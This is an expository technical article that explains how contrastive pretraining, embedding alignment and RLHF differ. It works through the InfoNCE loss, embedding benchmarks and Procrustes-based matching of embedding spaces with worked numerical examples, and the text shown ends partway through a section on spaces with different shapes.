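# Contrastive pretraining, embedding alignment and RLHF compared as ways to align language models

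## Two meanings of "alignment" and the models they apply to

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting one small piece at a time. Developers of chat systems such as ChatGPT train their language models further so that the models answer questions and carry out requests. "Alignment" is a common name for this further training. Researchers also use the word for making the internal representations of two systems agree.

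Of the three methods, only reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is meant to align a model in the sense of making it behave as people want. It uses people's judgements of a model's responses to change which responses the model gives. Contrastive pretraining teaches a network which texts belong together, and embedding alignment maps one model's numerical representations onto another's. Both share some mathematics with RLHF, and developers sometimes combine them with it.

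### Next-token prediction and base models

Language models work on tokens, chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide to language models for researchers. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ is the product of the individual predictions:

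$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over a huge collection of web pages, books and code. They adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. They minimise the negative logarithm of that probability, added up over the collection. A true next token given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the total, and one given a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF that models often train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

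Nobody has to label this data, because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position. The task is still demanding. Archit Sharma's Stanford lecture slides, *The Post-Training Frontier*, give the example of a film review whose writer got nothing from the two hours except the popcorn and the drink. To predict the word after "The movie was", a model has to infer the writer's opinion.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, including instructions. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3 began its output with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and went on with similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable continuation because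 the prompt could well come from a list of exercises, where more exercises are likely to follow. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a shorter example, in which a model asked to translate "The small dog" into French finished the English sentence by having the dog cross the road.

These examples show a tendency rather than a fixed inability. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, and the model produced four multiple-choice options without choosing one. They picked their prompts to illustrate this behaviour, and say that GPT-3 does answer the question about half the time. More careful prompting also helps. Lambert notes that newer base models are becoming more flexible through better data mixtures and midtraining, a stage of training on more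 targeted material. In his example, Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006, then runs on to the governor of Florida and an Arizona senator. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size with further training, names the president, gives his dates in office and stops.

Developers close this gap with post-training, which covers everything they do to a base model after pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into two main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning, the model trains on example instructions with good responses. In preference alignment, which includes RLHF, it trains on judgements about which of several responses is better. Applying both usually produces a chat model.

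SFT keeps the next-token loss of pretraining and changes only the data. Ouyang and colleagues call the language-modelling objective misaligned, but the objective they describe is predicting the next token *on a webpage from the internet*, and the web pages contribute at least as much to the problem as the loss does. A model trained on web pages will continue an instruction as a web page might. Training it with the same loss on questions with good answers teaches it to answer.

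### Embeddings and what an embedding model returns

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text, an image or some other input. An embedding model is a network trained to output these vectors. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu et al., 2022) describes models that read a text with a special marker at each end. The embedding is the vector that the last layer computes at the closing marker. It contains 1,024 numbers in the smallest model and 12,288 in the largest, whether the input is one word or several paragraphs.

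The individual numbers mean little to a human reader. Their use lies in comparison, and the standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(x,y)=\frac{v_x\cdot v_y}{\lVert v_x\rVert\,\lVert v_y\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The denominator divides by their lengths, so only their direction affects the score. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and score 1. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles and score 0, and (1, 2) and (−1, −2) are opposite and score −1. Real embeddings have many more entries, but the calculation is the same. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* (2022), the vector for "canine companions say" is closer to the vector for "woof" than to the one for "meow".

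This makes embeddings well suited to search. A company can compute and store the vectors for millions of documents in advance, then compare each new query with all of them using little computation. But the training determines which texts count as close. OpenAI, for example, released separate families of models tuned for text similarity, text search and code search.

Chat models also contain vectors called embeddings, which causes some confusion. A language model first looks up a vector for each token. Barolo describes how each layer then updates that vector based on the surrounding words, so that "bank" next to "river" ends up different from "bank" next to "money". Each of these vectors belongs to a single token and does not summarize the whole text. Neelakantan and colleagues point out that most GPT-type models never learn a summary vector, since information about the input is spread across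 many internal vectors. Getting a single useful vector from such a network requires training it for that purpose.

An embedding model and a chat model can therefore use the same kind of network and accept the same input but return different outputs. Given the request about the moon landing, an embedding model runs once and returns a list of numbers, which a search program could use to find articles on the subject. A chat model runs once for each token of its reply and returns an explanation.

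### Agreement of representations, agreement with people

The first sense of "alignment" concerns vectors like these. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more information-processing systems agree. The systems may be brains as well as neural networks, and the aims of the research vary:

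- Measuring: researchers show the same pictures to people and to a network, for instance, and check whether both treat the same pairs as similar.
- Bridging: they learn a projection that carries the vectors of two systems into a shared space, typically leaving both systems as they were.
- Increasing: they retrain one system so that its representations come to resemble the other's, as when a small network learns to imitate a large one.

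Embedding alignment connects the representations of two systems. It can use matched examples, in which both systems represent the same content, but it does not always need them.

The second sense concerns behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues want a language model to act in accordance with the user's intention, including explicit wishes, such as having an instruction followed, and implicit ones, such as not being misled. People have to judge the model's outputs to assess this, because it can't be determined from the geometry of two sets of vectors. The judgements therefore depend on who makes them. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their hired labelers and themselves, and not to human values in general.

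Researchers use "model alignment" in both senses. Muttenthaler and colleagues list it among the other names for representational alignment in the literature, while Jurafsky and Martin use it for training that adjusts language models to human needs. "Embedding alignment" and "preference alignment" are less ambiguous terms.

Some researchers think the first kind of agreement supports the second. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that people's values depend on the concepts they use to make sense of a situation, so a system that represents the situation differently can be systematically wrong about those values. They develop this argument formally for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their actions. Experiments in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*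 (2023) fit this view. Agents whose representations were closer to those of humans learned human value functions faster and more safely, and generalised better to new examples.

Those agents still had to learn the values, although human-like representations made the learning easier. Muttenthaler and colleagues also review findings that closer representational alignment does not always bring better performance or more aligned behaviour, and that better-performing object-recognition models often agree less with human judgements. All of this work compares machines with people, whereas embedding alignment usually matches one machine's vectors with another's, so any support it gets from the argument from shared concepts is weaker still.

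### Where contrastive training comes in the sequence

Chat models are pretrained with next-token prediction, despite what the name "contrastive pretraining" suggests. Sharma's overview of how developers train language models has four stages: pretraining on large amounts of mostly internet data, midtraining, SFT and reinforcement learning. Contrastive training is usually a later step that turns a network pretrained on next-token prediction into an embedding model instead of a chat model.

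Despite its title, "Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training" describes contrastive training that comes after ordinary pretraining. Neelakantan and colleagues started with GPT models that had already learned next-token prediction, then trained them to pick out the true neighbour of a passage from among other passages. They report that the contrastive signal alone was not enough to learn useful representations, and that starting from pretrained models overcame this. Their contrastive stage is "pre-training" in the sense that it uses unlabelled text and precedes optional fine-tuning on labelled datasets. The terms are also easy to confuse because Lambert describes preference training as using a "contrastive loss". This loss contrasts a better and a worse response to one prompt, and the resulting model still generates text.

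OpenAI announced embedding models and instruction-following models, both descended from GPT-3, in the same week. Its page for *Text and code embeddings by contrastive pre-training* is dated January 24, 2022, and the next day it announced that the embedding models, "descendants of GPT‑3", were available to its customers. On January 27 it announced InstructGPT, the instruction-following models, which it had made by fine-tuning GPT-3 with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes them in full, was published on March 4.

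The largest embedding model and the largest InstructGPT model each had 175 billion parameters. Given a prompt, the embedding model returns 12,288 numbers and the InstructGPT model returns a written answer. The parallel between the two families is not exact. The code embedding models started from Codex, OpenAI's model for program code, and OpenAI trained the InstructGPT versions available to customers on the same human feedback data but with a slightly different method from the published one.

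The table sets out the three methods in their usual form. For RLHF it covers the steps after SFT.

| Method | Training data | What the training scores | What it changes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive pretraining | Pairs of texts that belong together, such as neighbouring passages on the web | The cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings, for true pairs against other pairings | The parameters of the network | An embedding model: text in, one vector out |
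| Embedding alignment | Embeddings from two existing models, with or without matched pairs | How well the vectors of one model, once mapped, coincide with those of the other | The map between the two spaces; both models usually stay as they are | A map that carries vectors from one space into another |
| RLHF | Human comparisons of responses to the same prompt, and further prompts for the model to answer | Whole responses, through a reward model that predicts which one people would prefer | The parameters of the language model | A language model that gives different responses: text in, text out |

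## How contrastive training builds an embedding space

In contrastive training, developers put several pairs of related texts into one batch and train a network until its embeddings alone can be used to match each text with its partner. A text's position in the embedding space results from training on a very large number of these batches, and nobody chooses it in advance.

### One training step

Take a batch of three pairs, each a question with its answer. The questions ask how long bread dough should rise, how hot the oven should be for a loaf, and when a tax return is due. The network encodes all six texts separately, so it computes a question's embedding without any access to the answer. A program then calculates the cosine similarity of every question with every answer. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

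| | Answer about rising | Answer about the oven | Answer about tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about rising | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Question about the oven | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Question about tax | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The diagonal holds the positive pairs. The other six entries are negative pairs, which don't have to be collected separately because they come from the rest of the batch. A batch of $N$ pairs gives $N$ positives and $N^2-N$ negatives from only $2N$ encodings.

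The standard loss for this exercise is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced and tried out on speech, images, text and simulated 3D environments. It treats each row of the table as a multiple-choice question. For text $x_i$ with true partner $y_i$, the loss is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(x_i,y_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\text{sim}(x_i,y_j)/\tau)}$$

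The formula divides each cosine by the temperature $\tau$, takes the exponential and divides by the total for the row, which turns the row into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the true partner's probability. Next-token prediction uses the same quantity, with the tokens of the vocabulary as the candidates. Preference training also uses a loss of this form, with two responses as the candidates.

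At a temperature of 0.1, the cosines in the first row become 8, 5 and 1. Their exponentials are about 2,981, 148 and 2.7, so the true partner gets a probability of about 0.95 and the loss is about 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are about 2.23, 1.65 and 1.11, so the partner's probability falls to about 0.45 and the loss rises to about 0.8, although the embeddings are the same.

Neelakantan and colleagues also apply the loss down the columns, which trains the network to match answers to questions, and average the two losses. The first column contains 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and at the lower temperature the 0.8 gets a probability of 0.98.

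Training then needs to know how the loss responds to each cosine. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, give the gradients. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between $x_i$ and $y_j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the formula assigns to that candidate, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{ii}}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k\neq i}P_{ik},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{ij}}=\frac{1}{\tau}P_{ij}\quad(j\neq i)$$

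Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the cosine of the true pair and lowers those of the negatives. The upward pull on the true pair always equals the sum of the downward pushes on the negatives. In the first row at temperature 0.1, the pull is about 0.48, the push on the answer about the oven is 0.47, and the push on the answer about tax is less than 0.01.

Training changes the cosines indirectly, by adjusting the network's parameters. This moves the embeddings of all texts, including those outside the batch. A network that has learned to place questions about dough near answers about dough will therefore do something similar with questions that were not in its training data.

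### Temperature and negatives

The oven answer receives almost all of the push because it is the more plausible mistake. Researchers call such a candidate a hard negative. A lower temperature concentrates the push more strongly on hard negatives. The oven answer receives about 98 per cent of the total push at temperature 0.1, but only 60 per cent at temperature 1.

A low temperature is also necessary because cosines range only from −1 to 1. At temperature 1, a candidate with a cosine of 1 gets only about 7.4 times the weight of a candidate with a cosine of −1. Neelakantan and colleagues trained their largest model on batches of 4,976 pairs. At temperature 1, the true partner's probability in such a batch could never exceed 0.15 per cent, even if its cosine were 1 and all the others were −1. The team learned the temperature along with the network's parameters. Others fix it in advance; *Non-Linguistic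 Supervision for Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2022) uses 0.05.

Wang and Liu tested image models at both extremes of temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss pushes away only the nearest negative, and their models learned nothing useful. At very high temperatures, it pushes all negatives away equally, and the models did much worse than with the ordinary loss. Explicitly selecting hard negatives made the high-temperature version competitive, which suggests that the loss works because it gives hard negatives more weight.

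However, the nearest negatives are also the most likely to be wrongly labelled. If a batch contains two questions about rising dough, the answer to one may also answer the other, but the loss will still push that answer away from the other question. Wang and Liu call this the uniformity-tolerance dilemma. Their image embeddings were more evenly spread at a temperature of 0.07, but images of the same kind formed clearer clusters at 0.2.

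Developers can also get more hard negatives by using larger batches. When Neelakantan and colleagues raised the batch size of their smallest model from 1,536 to 12,288, its score on a question-answering search test rose from 71.4 to 84.7, on a scale where 100 means the right passage always comes first. They attribute the gain to larger batches being more likely to include hard negatives.

### What the best possible score measures

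InfoNCE has a known optimum, and it shows what an embedding model learns to estimate. Suppose that one of $N$ candidates came from $p(y\mid x)$, the distribution of true partners of $x$, and that the rest came from $p(y)$, the distribution of all candidates. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate $i$ is the true partner is

$$P(i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_N)=\frac{p(y_i\mid x)\prod_{l\neq i}p(y_l)}{\sum_j p(y_j\mid x)\prod_{l\neq j}p(y_l)}=\frac{p(y_i\mid x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_j p(y_j\mid x)/p(y_j)}$$

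The second form follows from dividing the top and bottom by the product of all the $p(y_l)$. No model can do better on average than to output these probabilities. InfoNCE computes its own probabilities from the exponentials of a score $s(x,y)$, here the cosine divided by the temperature. The two agree when the exponential of the score is proportional to the ratio, so the best score is

$$s^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}+c(x)$$

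The term $c(x)$ can take any value because it is the same for every candidate in the row and cancels out. When the loss is also computed over the columns, the term can't depend on $x$ either, so it must be a constant.

The ratio measures how much more often $y$ accompanies $x$ than it would by chance. If a passage on rising dough makes up 1 in 10,000 of all answers but 1 in 100 of the answers to a certain question, the ratio is 100 and its logarithm is 4.6. A stock phrase such as "Thanks for your question" may be the most common reply overall, but it is no more common after this question than after any other, so its ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

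A language model estimates $p(y\mid x)$ itself and would give the stock phrase a high probability. It also has to account for every word of a reply, whereas a contrastive model only has to tell suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. Van den Oord and colleagues see the contrastive model's narrower task as an advantage. They argue that a model that has to reproduce a whole image uses much of its capacity on detail, since an image may contain thousands of bits of information while a label for one of 1,024 categories contains ten. However, a contrastive model can only score the candidates it receives.

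Averaged over true pairs, the logarithm of the ratio is the mutual information between $x$ and $y$, a measure of how much knowing one tells about the other. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the InfoNCE loss $\mathcal{L}_N$ puts a lower limit on it:

$$I(x;y)\geq \log N-\mathcal{L}_N$$

If the average loss with three candidates were 0.05, the mutual information would be at least 1.10 − 0.05 = 1.05. Since the loss can't fall below zero, this lower bound can't exceed 1.10 with three candidates. The limit rises to 7.3 with 1,536 candidates and 9.4 with 12,288.

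The original derivation relied on an approximation, but Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved the bound without it in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) found that InfoNCE underestimates mutual information even when the true value is below the ceiling. When the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE can certify at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 bits with 64.

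The evidence doesn't support the idea that large batches produce better embeddings because they raise this ceiling. The best score is the same for every $N$, and when Ryu and colleagues changed the loss to estimate mutual information much more accurately, the embeddings did no better on later tasks. They conclude that contrastive learning works because it learns the ratios in a structured form, as a comparison of two vectors.

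### Closeness and even spread

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so embeddings in effect lie on the surface of a sphere. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what the loss does to their arrangement. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of $x$ scaled to length one and $M$ is the number of negatives, the loss approaches a sum of two terms as $M$ grows:

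$$\lim_{M\to\infty}(\mathcal{L}-\log M)=-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[e^{f(x)\cdot f(x')/\tau}\big]\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $(x,y)$ is a positive pair and $x'$ is an item drawn at random. The term with positive pairs is lowest when the two items in each pair have identical embeddings. The term with random items is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, where such an arrangement is possible. Wang and Isola call these properties alignment and uniformity. Their "alignment" is the closeness of paired items within one space, and is unrelated to embedding alignment or preference alignment.

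Training needs both terms, one to bring partners together and one to spread texts over the sphere. A network that gave every text the same vector would bring all partners together perfectly, but its InfoNCE loss would be $\log N$, the same as random guessing. If a network scattered texts at random, they would cover the sphere, but partners would end up apart. Wang and Isola also trained models on two simple measures of closeness and spread instead of the contrastive loss, and got comparable or better results on downstream tasks.

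Closeness and spread don't fully determine which images end up near each other. Wang and Liu point out that the loss stays the same if two images and their altered copies exchange places in the space. If the training pairs only match each photograph with an altered copy of itself, a space with two photographs of dogs side by side can therefore have the same loss as one with a dog next to a lorry. Something other than the loss has to account for similar images being grouped together, such as the tendency of a network to give similar outputs for similar inputs, or what it learned in earlier training.

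For text, that earlier training is usually next-token prediction or something similar. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) discusses a known weakness of the vectors this training produces, which crowd into a narrow cone so that unrelated sentences look alike. Contrastive training spreads them out. The effect shows up in the average scores that *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) lists for the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a large collection of tests for embeddings. Without contrastive training, BERT, a 2018 language model that learned by filling in missing words, averages 38.3, below the 42.0 of GloVe, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector. With SimCSE's contrastive training, BERT reaches 45.5 using unlabelled sentences and 48.7 using labelled pairs.

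### The choice of pairs

The best score depends on $p(y\mid x)$, which depends on how developers choose the pairs. Nothing else in the loss defines what "similar" should mean. The ratio measures how strongly an answer goes with a question if developers pair questions with answers, or how strongly a translation goes with a sentence if they pair sentences with their translations.

Gao and colleagues tested this by training the same BERT model on different kinds of pairs. In the simplest version, each sentence is paired with itself. The model encodes it twice with dropout, a routine training technique that switches off a random tenth of the model's internal values. Different values are switched off each time, so the two embeddings differ slightly. The other sentences in the batch are the negatives.

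The table gives some of their results. The scores compare the model's cosines with human ratings of how similar two sentences are. A score of 100 would mean that both rank the sentence pairs in the same order.

| Positive pair | Score |
|---|---|
| The same sentence twice, with different dropout | 82.5 |
| The same sentence with one word deleted | 75.9 |
| A sentence and the one after it | 67.1 |
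| The same sentence twice, with identical dropout | 43.6 |
| A sentence and another that follows from it | 84.9 |
| A sentence and another that contradicts it | 77.6 |
| A sentence and another that follows from it, with contradictions as added negatives | 86.2 |

If both passes over a sentence use the same dropout mask, the two embeddings are identical and their cosine similarity is always 1. The loss then pushes the other sentences in the batch away, but nothing keeps similar sentences close together. A small amount of noise is enough to prevent this.

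More surprisingly, a model trained to place sentences next to their contradictions still agreed fairly well with human ratings. This is probably because contradictory sentences tend to describe the same scene, so the model learned to recognise the subject and disregard what the sentence claimed about it. Using the contradictions as hard negatives taught the model to separate sentences from their contradictions, and gave the best score in the table.

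The partners in a pair can be different kinds of data. CLIP learns from images and the text that accompanies them on the internet. One network encodes the images and another the texts, and the model is trained to pick out the true pairs in each batch, as before (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports training on 400 million pairs. Replacing an objective that predicted the text with the contrastive one made learning about four times as efficient, which fits van den Oord and colleagues' argument about wasted detail. CLIP was also trained from scratch, so contrastive learning does not always require the pretrained network that Neelakantan and colleagues found necessary.

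Training on questions paired with the passages that answer them produces models suited to search. A question and its answer may share few words and would not count as similar sentences, so training has to bring together texts that differ in form. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* lists two versions of SGPT, an embedding model built on a GPT-type network with 5.8 billion parameters. The version trained on sentence pairs from logical-inference data averages 53.7 on MTEB, while the version trained on MS MARCO, a collection of search questions and passages, averages 58.8.

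### OpenAI's embedding models of 2022

Neelakantan and colleagues paired neighbouring passages of text, and also paired functions in program code with programmers' descriptions of them. They trained text models in four sizes, the smallest with 300 million parameters. The same encoder handles both halves of a pair. Giving the two halves different start and end markers made training more stable.

The table compares the 175-billion-parameter text model with earlier systems. None of the figures in the middle two columns involved labelled pairs.

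| Test | 175B model | Best earlier system without labelled pairs | Best earlier system with labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, average accuracy on seven tasks | 91.8 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MS MARCO search, rank of the right passage | 22.7 | 18.4 | 44.3 |
| Natural Questions search, right passage in the top 20 | 78.8 | 67.2 | 84.8 |
| Sentence similarity, agreement with human ratings | 71.1 | 79.8 | 83.6 |

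Simple classifiers trained on the embeddings performed very well, and larger embedding models gave better results. Search also improved with model size, although a model trained for the MS MARCO test still scored almost twice as high on it. On a wider set of eleven search tasks, the 6-billion-parameter model averaged 44.2, below the 47.6 of BM25, a standard keyword method. Further training on MS MARCO's questions and passages raised the model's average to 50.9. The code models scored 93.5 on a code-search test where the previous best was 77.4, but the larger code model was hardly better than the smaller one.

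The model did clearly worse on sentence similarity than SimCSE, which used a far smaller network. Neelakantan and colleagues also found that longer training improved search and classification but lowered similarity scores. They suggest that closeness means different things in the two kinds of task. A sentence and its negation may both be relevant to the same search, but few people would call them similar. This agrees with the low score for consecutive sentences in Gao and colleagues' experiments, since text that appears together is related but often not alike.

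### Embedding models in 2025 and 2026

The leading text embedding models are now built from the kind of large language models that underlie chat systems. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the usual construction in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* Developers remove the language-modelling head, the final layer that turns the network's internal vectors into probabilities for the next token, so that the model outputs one vector per token. They then combine these vectors into a single embedding, for example by averaging them, and train the model with InfoNCE, which brings the embeddings of related texts closer together.

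Most language models process text from left to right, so the vector for an early word contains nothing about later ones. This suits text generation but makes the vectors poor summaries of the text. *LLM2VEC-GEN* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2026) reviews several remedies. LLM2Vec, an earlier method from the same group, lets each token draw on the words on both sides, briefly trains the network to predict hidden words, and then applies SimCSE. Another method feeds the text in twice and uses only the vectors from the second copy, which can draw on the whole first copy.

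Developers also often put a short description of the task before the text so that one model can be used for search, clustering and other tasks. The model may not follow this description the way a chat model would.

BehnamGhader and colleagues argue that contrastive training on labelled pairs moves questions and documents into a new shared space that no longer matches the internal representations the original model used to produce its responses. They think SimCSE disturbs these representations less, because it mainly pushes random sentences apart and does not reorganise the space around judgements of relevance.

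MTEB is the usual benchmark for comparing the resulting embeddings. Its current English version has 41 tasks, which cover retrieval, reranking of search results, clustering, classification of single texts and of pairs, sentence similarity and summarization. MTEB also has multilingual and code versions. Scores are not comparable across versions, and the averages for BERT and SGPT come from an older one.

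In spring 2026 a model from Microsoft's Bing team led the multilingual ranking, as The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* reported. The top five were:

| Rank | Model | Parameters (billions) | Numbers in each embedding | "Zero-shot" share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harrier-oss-v1-27b | 27.0 | 5,376 | 78% |
| 2 | KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B-2511 | 11.8 | 3,840 | 73% |
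| 3 | llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 7.5 | 4,096 | 99% |
| 4 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 7.6 | 4,096 | 99% |
| 5 | gemini-embedding-001 | not listed | 3,072 | 99% |

Several embedding models are named after the language models they are built on, such as Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen3. Harrier's developers trained their embedding model on more than two billion examples and on synthetic data from GPT-5, a chat model.

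The last column gives the share of the benchmark's tasks whose training data the model did not use. The top two models used this data for roughly a quarter of the tasks, which is a reason for caution about the ranking. The ranking also depends on how the benchmark combines its results, in this case with a Borda count, which treats each task as a voter that ranks the models. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) warns that other ways of combining the scores can produce a different order, and notes that no single model is best at everything.

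Several newer models place images, audio or video in the same space as text, as CLIP did for images. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a small open model from Google that handles all four, and reports that it outperforms models two to twelve times its size. Users can shorten its embeddings to save storage. The *OpenEmbed* family, from UCSC-VLAA, a university research group in California, comes with its training data and code, so others can examine the pairs it was trained on. *WeMM-Embedding* (Zhou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes models from Tencent that train first on a very large multimodal dataset and then on a smaller, curated one with finer judgements of relevance. The largest, with 9 billion parameters, scored 80.6 on MMEB-v2, a benchmark for multimodal embeddings whose scores can't be compared with those of MTEB.

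## How two embedding spaces are matched without paired examples

Two embedding models can arrange texts in a similar way and still produce vectors that look unrelated. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the 768-dimensional vectors that two models, GTR and Granite, produce for the same texts. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a text was −0.03, about what would be expected for unrelated vectors.

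One reason two embedding spaces can differ is that the InfoNCE loss depends only on the cosines between embeddings, which stay the same when the whole space is rotated. Two training runs can therefore reach the same loss with spaces rotated differently. Embedding alignment aims to find a map that undoes this difference.

### Matching with known pairs

The task is easiest when both models have embedded some of the same texts. Let the columns of a matrix $X$ be the source model's vectors for $n$ texts, and let the columns of $Y$ be the target model's vectors for the same texts in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix $W$ that brings the mapped vectors as close as possible to their partners:

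$$W^*=\arg\min_{W^\top W=I}\lVert WX-Y\rVert_F$$

The method minimises the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding entries of $WX$ and $Y$. The condition $W^\top W=I$ restricts $W$ to rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths, distances and dot products, so texts that were close together in the source space are equally close after mapping.

The problem has an exact solution, which Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, credit to a 1966 paper by Schönemann. Squaring the objective and multiplying it out gives

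$$\lVert WX-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(WXY^\top)$$

Only the last term depends on $W$, so the best $W$ makes that trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as large as possible. A singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes and another rotation or reflection. If $YX^\top=U\Sigma V^\top$, the trace equals $\sum_i\sigma_i\,(U^\top WV)_{ii}$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the amounts of stretch and are never negative. The matrix $U^\top WV$ is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The trace is largest when all its diagonal entries equal 1, which gives

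$$W^*=UV^\top$$

Suppose the source model puts a text about dogs at (1, 0) and one about tax at (0, 1), while the target model puts them at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn anticlockwise maps the source positions onto the target positions. The same turn moves a third text, about puppies, from (0.9, 0.4) to (−0.4, 0.9). Its cosine similarity with the text about dogs is 0.91 both before and after the turn.

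Conneau and colleagues trace this use of linear maps to Tomas Mikolov and others, who in 2013 used a dictionary of 5,000 word pairs to learn a map for translating words. Neural networks with several layers did no better than a single matrix. Later researchers improved the results by requiring the matrix to be orthogonal.

### Word translation without a dictionary

Conneau and colleagues then matched the spaces without a dictionary. For each language, they took 300-dimensional embeddings of the 200,000 most frequent words, trained with a standard method on that language's Wikipedia alone. Their procedure first finds a rough map between the two spaces by adversarial training, then refines it with Procrustes.

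Adversarial training uses a second network, the discriminator. It receives a vector and estimates the probability that the vector is a mapped source word and not a real target word. For $n$ source words $x_i$ and $m$ target words $y_j$, the discriminator's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_D=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(\text{source}\mid Wx_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P(\text{target}\mid y_j)$$

The loss for $W$ is the same expression with the two labels swapped. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to tell the languages apart and updating $W$ to make that harder. If $W$ mapped one set of embeddings exactly onto the other, the discriminator could do no better than chance. A small correction after each update keeps $W$ close to orthogonal.

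The program has to match the two embedding spaces by their shape, including where the words are dense and which groups of words lie near each other, because no training example pairs the English "cat" with the Italian "gatto".

The rough map works best for frequent words, so the program collects pairs of frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours, treats them as a dictionary and solves the Procrustes problem for them. Repeating these steps usually improves accuracy by less than one percentage point.

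A remaining difficulty is that some words, called hubs, are the nearest neighbour of a great many others. Conneau and colleagues correct for this by comparing words with an adjusted score:

$$\text{CSLS}(Wx,y)=2\cos(Wx,y)-r_T(Wx)-r_S(y)$$

Here $r_T(Wx)$ is the average cosine between the mapped word and its nearest neighbours in the target language, and $r_S(y)$ is the same average for the target word. Suppose a mapped word has a cosine of 0.60 with a hub whose average is 0.60, and 0.55 with another word whose average is 0.40. The hub would be the translation based on cosine alone, but after the adjustment it scores $0.60-r_T$ and the other word scores $0.70-r_T$, so the other word is chosen.

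On a standard English–Italian test, the method translated 66.2 per cent of words correctly, against 63.7 per cent for the best method that used a dictionary. Optimal transport can replace adversarial training for finding the rough map. It pairs up the points of the two clouds so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (2018) reports significantly better results with this approach. The paper also reports that the refinement step improves maps learned from a dictionary.

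### Spaces with different shapes

These methods rely on the two embedding spaces having nearly the same shape. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tested this assumption in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* by linking each word to its nearest neighbours and comparing the networks across languages. The networks differed even for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations. For English nouns and their Spanish translations, the networks had the same structure in only one of ten random samples.

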